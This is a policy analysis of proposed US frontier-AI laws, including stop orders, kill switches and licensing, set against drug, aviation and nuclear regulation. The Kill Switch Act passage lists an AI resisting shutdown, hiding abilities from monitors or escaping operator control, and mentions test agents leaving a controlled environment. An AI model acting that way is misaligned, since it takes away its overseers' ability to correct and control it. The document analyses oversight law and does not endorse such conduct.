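Fines work only if they are large compared with what a company earns by breaking the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill with fines of up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation, which state attorneys general who opted in could enforce alongside the U.S. attorney general. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill to strengthen New York's RAISE Act, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. But a company with yearly revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82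 million a day, so it could pay $1 million a day for months rather than postpone a profitable launch.

A prison sentence is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could go to prison for up to ten years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would allow sentences of up to 20 years. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the bill would also bar individual offenders from the industry for a decade.

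### Who has to prove what

Under a licence, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a stop order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. When the evidence is weak, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof.

UK AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, for example, narrowed the model's true success rate at taking over a simulated network only to between about 7% and 65%. Suppose the law treated a rate above 20% as too dangerous. The test could not establish whether the model exceeded that limit, so the outcome would depend on who had to prove it. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to show that the rate was below 20% to get a licence, but it would go on sale if the government had to show that the rate was above 20% to issue a stop order.

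The burden of proof also affects who wants more testing. A developer waiting for a licence has good reason to pay for another hundred test attempts. If it can instead sell its model until somebody proves it dangerous, it may prefer to avoid further testing, and it controls most of the evidence. Stop orders therefore need strong rules on access for outside testers.

In Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill would require federal permits for advanced AI development. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and that every charter would need renewal after ten years. Developers would also have to demonstrate the safety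 of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities before release. Jayapal's proposal does not define "AI company", and she had not introduced it as a bill as of 28 November.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. An order could cover the whole model, or only certain users, purposes or ways of getting access. It could also be limited to times when a particular safeguard is missing.

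In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the process always starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of danger. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, unless the danger is too immediate to allow time for these steps. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

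The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

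A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order must also state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer that applies to have it lifted.

The developer can challenge the Secretary's evidence in court only after a final order, and the case goes to the federal district court in Washington. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the Secretary had judged the danger correctly. A provisional order could delay a launch by up to 45 days. If the Secretary let it expire without issuing a final order, no court could review its factual basis, although the developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

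*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, identifies a different gap: the government would learn of some incidents but be unable to respond with an emergency order. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers would have to report require no actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to report it, but the Secretary could not use an emergency order unless the theft created an imminent catastrophic risk.

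A corrective order would suit that case better, because the government could give the developer two weeks to close the hole the thief had used. Such a power would fit naturally in Trahan's November revision of the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that, as of 26 November, no bill text had followed her summary. Until the text is available, nobody can compare the trigger, deadline and penalty for a corrective order with those for an emergency order.

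### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds the draft covers.

The law firm adds that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed reached the draft's threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The threshold concerns future harm, so a small incident could still support an order if it revealed a much larger danger. But the department would have to convince a judge without a past disaster as evidence.

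Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Unlike the court procedure in the draft, such thresholds would shift part of the burden of proof to the developer. Amodei called his proposals an early outline, and they would need much more detail to become law.

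### The AI Kill Switch Act: after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. Unintended conduct by a model counts as an incident if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Resisting a shutdown, hiding abilities from a monitor or escaping the operator's control also counts, even if nobody is hurt.

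The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Lieu and his Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left the controlled environment, but the developer would have a good reply in the bill's wording.

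The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model until it had a full year of large sales. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and could correct this.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. This objection is stronger for an attack that lasts minutes than for a model that keeps misbehaving for weeks. He also warns that companies might meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety, but that objection would apply to nearly any safety standard.

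### The Senate's proposals

In September, Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block certain AI models that it judged unsafe (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could then challenge the decision in federal court. They were also considering a duty of care, which would require AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

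A duty of care would set how carefully a developer must design a model, and a court could later decide whether the developer had been careful enough. Only a power to block would let the government act before release.

A separate Senate bill, which failed to advance in September, would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. That would have given officials time to test a model, but they could have acted on a bad result only if they also had the power to refuse release.

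The SAFE AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July, focuses on testing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test and verify models, and a ban on software meant to bypass their safety controls. The bill closely resembles Warner's Secure AI Act and may be the same proposal under another name. Tests led by the institute would give a regulator better evidence, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

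| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How long an order lasts | Penalty for defying it | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Up to $10 million a day; prison | Hearing at Commerce, then district court |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably up to the judge | Presumably contempt of court | Presumably a higher court |
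| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | Up to $20 million a day | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Senate talks | Model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law, and bills Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

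The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had 11 co-sponsors from both parties as of 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, the bill should get attention next year, because Lieu will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January.

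Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November. The Sanders-Casar bill has been before both chambers since September. New proposals are still arriving, including the one outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), dated 19 November.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, and President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry.

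### A disputed test two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March, its outside assessor reports that the model took over a simulated hospital network in 8 of 10 attempts and that testers defeated the model's safeguards in six days. The developer replies that the simulated network had no defenders and that it has already repaired the safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that considered the risk imminent would have until 4 March to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. A demonstrated ability to hack would not be enough. The Secretary would also need grounds to believe that releasing or using the model created a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The assessor's report might provide them, since an attack on real hospitals could kill patients. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 10 March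 and everyone then took as long as the law allowed, the dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 20 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 19 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 24 April | The provisional order expires unless a final order replaces it |
| 23 July | A final order issued on 24 April expires unless the Secretary renews it |

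The developer could lose 40 days after its planned launch before a court could examine the Secretary's evidence, and 130 days in total even if the order was not renewed. A narrower order might let vetted hospitals and security firms use the model while a second team tried to break the repaired safeguards. That would harm the developer much less and produce evidence about the main point in dispute.

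Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also report within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have about 11 days to prepare its case and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but in this case the judge would have to compare two technical accounts of the safeguards, probably with help from experts. If the judge had not ruled by 15 March, or found the evidence evenly balanced, the developer could launch.

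Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not act before the launch, because a result from a structured test is not an incident. Suppose the bill's definitions covered the model, and in April it disrupted real hospitals and caused $150 million of damage that nobody at the company intended. The Secretary could order a shutdown at once. The developer would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. An unanswered petition would count as rejected. The model would stay off in the meantime unless a court intervened.

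A licence would produce the simplest result. The developer could not launch until it had satisfied the regulator, so the disagreement alone would delay the release.

### After the weights are public or stolen

A stop order works best when only the developer has copies of the weights, because an order to the developer doesn't stop others from running their copies.

The FRONTIER Act is written to make orders harder to evade. An order would cover versions of the model that had been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. But it probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and anyone who had stolen them would ignore it.

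Cloud companies could help, because many people who copy a frontier model do not own the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits:

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes

That is far too large for an ordinary laptop, but a customer could run it on a single rented server with eight chips of 80 gigabytes each. A cloud company could compare files on its servers with a digital fingerprint of the banned weights, though changing one weight would change the fingerprint. If the customer encrypted the file, the company might not see the weights. Identity checks on customers, like those ControlAI proposes for its compute licence, would help the company trace and close a suspicious account. Sites that distribute models could also delete public copies, which would slow casual users.

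The law would have to give cloud companies clear duties. The FRONTIER Act's order would probably bind a company that hosts a model for its developer, once the company knew of the order. If a customer had uploaded an independent copy, the government would need another legal power. The AI Kill Switch Act covers operators as well as developers of AI systems, so it could apply to a large cloud company that sells access to another company's model, but its revenue threshold would exempt a small host. Any American order would be hard to enforce on a server in a country that refused to cooperate.

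Even an incomplete shutdown could give hospitals or power companies time to repair the flaws that a model exploits. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so investigators could find out what went wrong.

### Preventing political misuse

When President Trump signed the June order on voluntary reviews, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such moves could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware quoted him in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

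Published reasons would make unequal treatment easier to detect. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish each final order and explain any redactions. Provisional orders would go to congressional committees within three days, but the Secretary would not have to publish them. A company could therefore miss its launch date without the public learning why. The Act would still be more open than the current voluntary reviews. The administration had not released the framework for those reviews as of 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

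Judicial review protects a developer best when it comes before the order, as in Anthropic's draft, but the government may then lose time it needs in an emergency. A compromise would let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, seven days. That would also remove the FRONTIER Act's 45-day gap.

Time limits on suspensions force officials to justify extending them with current evidence. The FRONTIER Act sets such limits, but an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could last indefinitely. The AI Kill Switch Act requires action "proportionate" to the incident, which would give a developer an argument against an old order, but the developer would have to ask for review within 60 days of receiving the order.

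The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. A developer could sue to stop an order that broke this rule. Officials might avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as export control. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the rule could also block emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, because another law could authorise such a restriction only if it referred expressly to section 8.

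These protections deal with orders the government should not have issued, but a Secretary could also help a favoured company by ignoring a dangerous test result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" act but does not have to, and section 8 gives outsiders no way to demand an order. Under a licensing system, an official would at least have to sign an approval, and a court or a later Congress could ask what evidence supported it.

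## Would licensing make AI safer, and what would it cost?

Official approval makes a model safer only if the review finds dangers that the developer would have missed or ignored. Supporters and opponents of licensing both usually look to medicine for evidence. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that officials were considering a process under which risky models would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Aircraft and nuclear reactors also need advance approval, which has shown different strengths and weaknesses in those industries.

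### The case for approval in advance

The first argument for licensing is that liability comes too late for some harms. If an AI system helped cause an epidemic, a court could not undo it, and no AI company could pay for the damage.

The second argument is that a licence makes developers produce evidence they might otherwise prefer not to have. Suppose a $5 million test has a 10% chance of revealing a serious danger. A clean result gains the developer little, while a bad one forces it to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. The developer may therefore skip the test unless the law makes it a condition of release.

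The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, describes this burden of proof as one of the main strengths of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A former FDA chief counsel told the institute that companies have an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology" because they have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), quoted in *Certified Safe*, FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell similarly expect a regulator to demand more evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies do more testing than they otherwise would.

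The argument is convincing but limited, because an applicant produces the evidence that the regulator asks for. If nobody thinks to ask about a danger, a licence gives the developer no extra reason to look for it.

### Drugs: trials that start small

A new drug goes through three main phases of trials in people. The first usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients, and the third 300 to 3,000. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of the remainder pass the third:

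0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 = 5.8%, and 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 = 6.9%

About 14 of every 15 drugs that enter trials never complete them, many because they don't work rather than because they are dangerous. Because trials are run in stages, a dangerous drug usually harms a few dozen people instead of millions.

The FDA's best-known success came before the modern trial rules, when it declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. *Certified Safe* counts 17 such births in the United States. But the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

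Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, but the FDA's review is a small part of that. According to *Certified Safe*, the median review fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose. A set of trials can cost tens of millions of dollars. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the FDA's budget at $8 billion and its staff at about 18,000.

AI meets some of the conditions that make this work. There are few applicants, and the developer of a hosted model can start with a small group of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. However, a drug has a stated use, a dose and a type of patient, and its formula stays the same after approval. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and its developer may update it every month. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms, risks that can spread from one system or user to others, and the number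 of companies that contribute to a finished AI product.

The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a checkpoint works best once a risk is visible but before it can spread. Drugs reach that point when they are sold, but an AI risk might first appear in the training data, during training, or when another company connects the model to its customers' bank accounts. The institute therefore wants approval to be required for the underlying model and, in high-risk fields, again for products built on it.

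The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach would work best for those products. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on patients whose illnesses it already knows, but nobody can list every harm the underlying model might cause. For such models, the Institute suggests regulators draw on how financial authorities handle risks to the whole banking system.

The FDA's experience supports part of this. By August 2024 it had authorised about 950 medical devices that use AI, nearly all for narrow tasks. It also approves certain updates in advance, which manufacturers can then make without a new application. But a frontier licence could cover just a few catastrophic harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave ordinary errors to the regulators of medicine or banking. The licensing body would then not have to predict every use, which makes AI Now's objection much less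 serious, though this approach doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody has listed.

### Aircraft: checks by the manufacturer

The FAA relies heavily on aircraft manufacturers' engineers and authorises some of them to check compliance on its behalf. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since so many AI experts work for developers.

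The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator can approve an unsafe product. Boeing applied for FAA approval in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

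A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had failed to pass on concerns. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. During a five-year approval process, the FAA had missed a fault that Boeing understood better than it did.

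The MAX was also an update of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967, so Boeing could rely on much of the earlier approval. AI developers would want the same treatment for new versions of their models, and it would carry the same risk.

American aviation still has an excellent record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in commercial aviation since 2010, but that figure excludes both MAX crashes because they happened abroad. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington between an airliner and an army helicopter, which killed 67 people. That collision did not result from a mistake in approving the airliner's design. Flying is safe because approval works together with trained pilots, air traffic control, maintenance and independent accident investigation.

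Frontier AI, like aviation, has few manufacturers and very expensive products. But it has no agreed list of what makes the product safe, and nothing like the physics that lets an engineer calculate when a wing will break. It also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not approve aircraft. A legislature could create such a board without waiting for better tests.

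### Nuclear power: a very cautious licence

America's worst commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted about half of the reactor's core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor.

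Getting a licence can take years. NuScale applied for approval of a small nuclear reactor at the end of 2016. By its own account, the application took more than $500 million and two million working hours to prepare. The certification took effect in early 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another approval.

Obtaining a licence accounts for only part of the delay. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to build two reactors and got permission in February 2012, but the first did not enter commercial service until July 2023. The two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NRC rules also apply during construction, so they may have caused some of the later delay. *Certified Safe* notes that it is unclear how much regulation contributed to the decline of nuclear power, because demand for electricity also stopped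 growing. Where caution prevented a reactor from being built, coal or gas often supplied the electricity instead, causing deaths from air pollution that nobody attributed to the NRC.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Even that would be far too long for AI, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later.

Some features of nuclear licensing would transfer better. Both industries need scarce materials that a government can track (uranium for reactors, advanced chips for AI), and both have to protect dangerous things from theft. But reactor engineers can estimate risk from decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC aims to keep the chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. An AI regulator could set the same limit, but it doesn't have the data to check whether developers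 meet it. A thief can also copy a model to another country, which isn't possible with a reactor.

### Large companies and open models

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, argues that "paperwork favors the powerful" because large companies can afford lawyers and delays. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on research by Neel Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could concentrate market power in a few companies. Even Smith, who favours licensing, thinks that overly complex rules could lock in their dominance.

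The size of the problem depends on who needs a licence. A $20 million application would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. *Certified Safe* argues that only the largest projects would need approval, and that fees from big applicants could subsidise newcomers. This works for now, but the report also cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities it wants to regulate would fall from over $150 million to about $1 million by 2028. A licensing requirement based on a fixed level of capability could then apply to universities and start-ups.

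*Certified Safe* cites research on product approval suggesting that companies with many previous applications get faster decisions and need less evidence. Subsidising a newcomer's fees wouldn't give it that history with the regulator, so any licence would probably still protect incumbents to some extent. The regulator should at least publish how long each applicant waits.

A licence that required every developer to monitor use and be able to withdraw its model would effectively ban open-weight releases at the frontier, even though the requirement sounds neutral.

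Supporters of licensing would say this is its purpose, because a mistake is permanent. Critics can reply that open models let outsiders do safety research without a developer's permission. The studies of poisoned and filtered training data described earlier all used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which a frontier licence would not affect. For larger models, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes giving researchers access through the developer. That would provide much of the same benefit, but a company could make access difficult for a researcher who had embarrassed it.

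A sensible test for open release would compare the model with what people can already download. Refusing a release prevents very little harm if an equally capable model is already public. The case for refusal is much stronger when the new model is far more capable, but outside researchers also lose more.

### Developers abroad

A country can license only its own developers. When Hassett made his remarks, an adviser on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology objected that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months", according to Tech Policy Press. The adviser wanted the government to strengthen American systems instead of restricting American companies.

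Those two policies are compatible. If the forecast was right, holding back a dangerous model in May 2026 would have given banks and power companies until about November to repair the flaws it could exploit. Such a delay helps only if the time is used to make repairs, and it also reduces the American lead. A two-month review would use up a third of a six-month lead if the developer could do nothing else during it, though in practice the company would keep training its next model.

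A licence can cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, as the FDA covers imported drugs. It can also require security that keeps a rival from eliminating the lead through theft. But it can't stop Americans from downloading a foreign model, or overseas hackers from using one against them. The closer foreign developers are to the frontier, the less a national licence protects the public. This objection therefore supports international agreement, better defences and short reviews, but it doesn't show that six months of protection are worthless.

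### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* focuses mainly on delay. It cites beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after European regulators did, and estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for a good one. Delaying an AI model could slow many kinds of work at once, including medical research and software repair.

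The comparison with drugs exaggerates the harm of delay. A patient waiting for the first effective drug may have no alternative, but somebody waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one and misses only the improvement. *Certified Safe* also points out that most experiments on AI models are much quicker than clinical trials.

Suppose a new model would save 10,000 more lives a year than its predecessor, and a review takes 60 days:

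10,000 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,640 lives

The review would save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either figure well. Even people who agree about how licensing works will accept anything from a long review to almost none, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Cyber defence is a harder case, because attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws. Giving vetted defenders early access, which the essay also supports, removes much of the downside of licensing here. But it leaves out small hospitals and volunteer programmers, who are often the least protected, unless somebody vets them too.

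### False assurance and political abuse

A certificate can make people less careful. If a hospital sees that the government has approved a model, it may connect the model to patient records without checking what the approval covered. The passengers on the two MAX flights also had good reason to think that somebody had checked the software. False reassurance is a serious risk for AI because current tests have weaknesses and, as AI Now suggests, it may not be possible to list harms in advance.

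The usual remedy is to state the limits on the certificate, as a drug label lists approved uses and known side effects, and to keep monitoring after release. Labels help experts more than ordinary customers, who may notice only the word "approved". But developers already give customers assurances, and they have a stronger reason than a regulator to sound confident. A licence would do the most harm here if it led companies to stop their own checks, or if officials hid a mistake to protect their reputation.

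People who disagree about much else worry that licensing would be abused for political ends. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that any agency with power over releases would punish companies that politicians dislike. But he considers the informal American clearances of 2026 worse in some ways than a formal licence. Under a law passed by Congress, officials would have to give reasons, companies could appeal, and everyone could read what the government was allowed to do.

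The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of politics. It would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

These protections would work better against open favouritism than against informal pressure on a company waiting for permission. An emergency power to stop a model gives officials fewer chances to apply such pressure than licensing does. Published criteria and a firm deadline for licensing decisions would reduce that difference but not eliminate it.

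### Would a licence be a prior restraint on speech?

In the United States, a licence would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to forbid speech before anyone has heard it, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that an approval process for "speech-generating tools" like the one for drugs would probably be unconstitutional too.

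A court would first have to decide whether the licence restricts speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require an export licence for publishing the source code of encryption software. The court then withdrew the opinion to reconsider the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Neither case settles how courts would treat model weights, which are numbers that people publish and study but cannot read as an argument.

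The safeguards a licensing system needs depend partly on what the licence examines. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film was not legally protected. Licensing is attractive because the developer bears the burden of proof, but these rules, if applied to AI, would shift that burden to the regulator. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), however, the court accepted a permit system for large park events without all those safeguards. The permit did not depend on what people planned to say, and officials had to follow clear standards that a court could review.

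A licence could resemble either case. If the regulator refuses a model because it breaks into computers when running unsupervised, the government can plausibly say it is regulating conduct. If the regulator refuses a model because of what it tells users about biology, the decision looks more like censorship, though the government would have a very strong reason for it. Publishing weights probably has a better claim to protection than selling access to an agent that operates computers.

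No court has ruled on a licence for frontier models. A narrow law about dangerous actions, with short deadlines and quick access to a judge, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but a law that let officials judge a model's answers in general probably would not. Anthropic's draft bill, under which a judge decides before the government can block a model, comes closest to the *Freedman* rules, but it gives up most of what a licence is meant to add.

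### Are weaker rules easier to run?

A Stanford HAI brief warns that licensing may not be feasible. It would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or approval, which could take months or years to create. But the brief adds that many of the same problems affect registration, disclosure and audits.

Registration still needs a rule about who has to register, and companies can change their products to avoid it. When the US government restricted exports of powerful chips to China in 2022, Nvidia soon offered a slower chip that the restrictions didn't cover. A developer could likewise stop training just below a threshold. Disclosure costs the government little only if nobody checks the contents. In 1994, congressional auditors found that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry. Auditors can check a developer's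 disclosure, but they need standards to check it against and access to the developer's systems, as a licensing agency would.

Licensing is difficult partly because it is hard to know anything reliable about frontier models. Weaker rules such as registration can start sooner because a poor register only wastes some time, whereas a poor licence can keep a useful model off the market. Registration would also help whichever system came later. If every model has an official name and version number, a regulator can tell that incident reports from a bank, a school and a software company all concern the same model.

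### One cyberattack under four systems

Suppose a model passes all its tests and goes on sale in March. In June, criminals find a new way around its safeguards and use the model to break into 400 companies. The attacks cause $5 billion of damage, but the developer has only $3 billion in assets.

| System | Before release | During the attack | For the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Requires the tests, which the model passes | Regulator can suspend the model at once | Nothing by itself |
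| Liability | Gives the developer a reason to take care | A court might order it to stop, usually later | Compensation if they win, up to what it can pay |
| Insurance | Insurer may demand better safeguards | Insurer has a reason to help limit the damage | Money up to the policy's limit |
| Disclosure with audits | Lets customers read the results and auditors check them | Can warn other companies | Evidence for a lawsuit |

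The licence fails to prevent the attack because the tests did not include the new method. Its value therefore depends on what it requires after the developer receives its certificate in March. If the developer had to monitor accounts and report misuse, it might notice the attack after the tenth break-in instead of the four hundredth. The regulator could then suspend the model and tell other developers to test for the same weakness.

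Unlike the official tests, liability gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that the regulator never listed. But that reason is too weak when a disaster could cost more than the company owns. If the developer thought there was a 1% chance of this attack, the expected damage would be $50 million, but its own expected loss would be only $30 million because it could not pay more than $3 billion. A company that cared only about its own money would therefore spend too little on prevention.

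The victims would also have to win their case. *Certified Safe* argues that negligence is hard to prove for models that nobody fully understands, and that a developer that followed normal industry practice would probably escape liability. Passing an official test would help its defence. A legislature could introduce strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, but the developer might still argue that the criminals caused the damage.

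Compulsory insurance would make some money available even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge less for better safeguards, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But they need data on past losses to set a fair price, and there have been few large AI accidents. They also rely on accidents happening at different times, whereas one flaw in a popular model could affect hundreds of customers in a week. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain catastrophic state-backed attacks. If the criminals worked for a government, some of the 400 companies' own policies might not pay.

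The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that governments have to step in where private insurance cannot cover severe risks. In the American nuclear industry, for example, each plant carries $500 million of private cover, and after a larger accident every reactor's owner has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses. AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If ten developers each contributed $160 million, the pool would hold $1.6 billion, about a third of the damage in this example.

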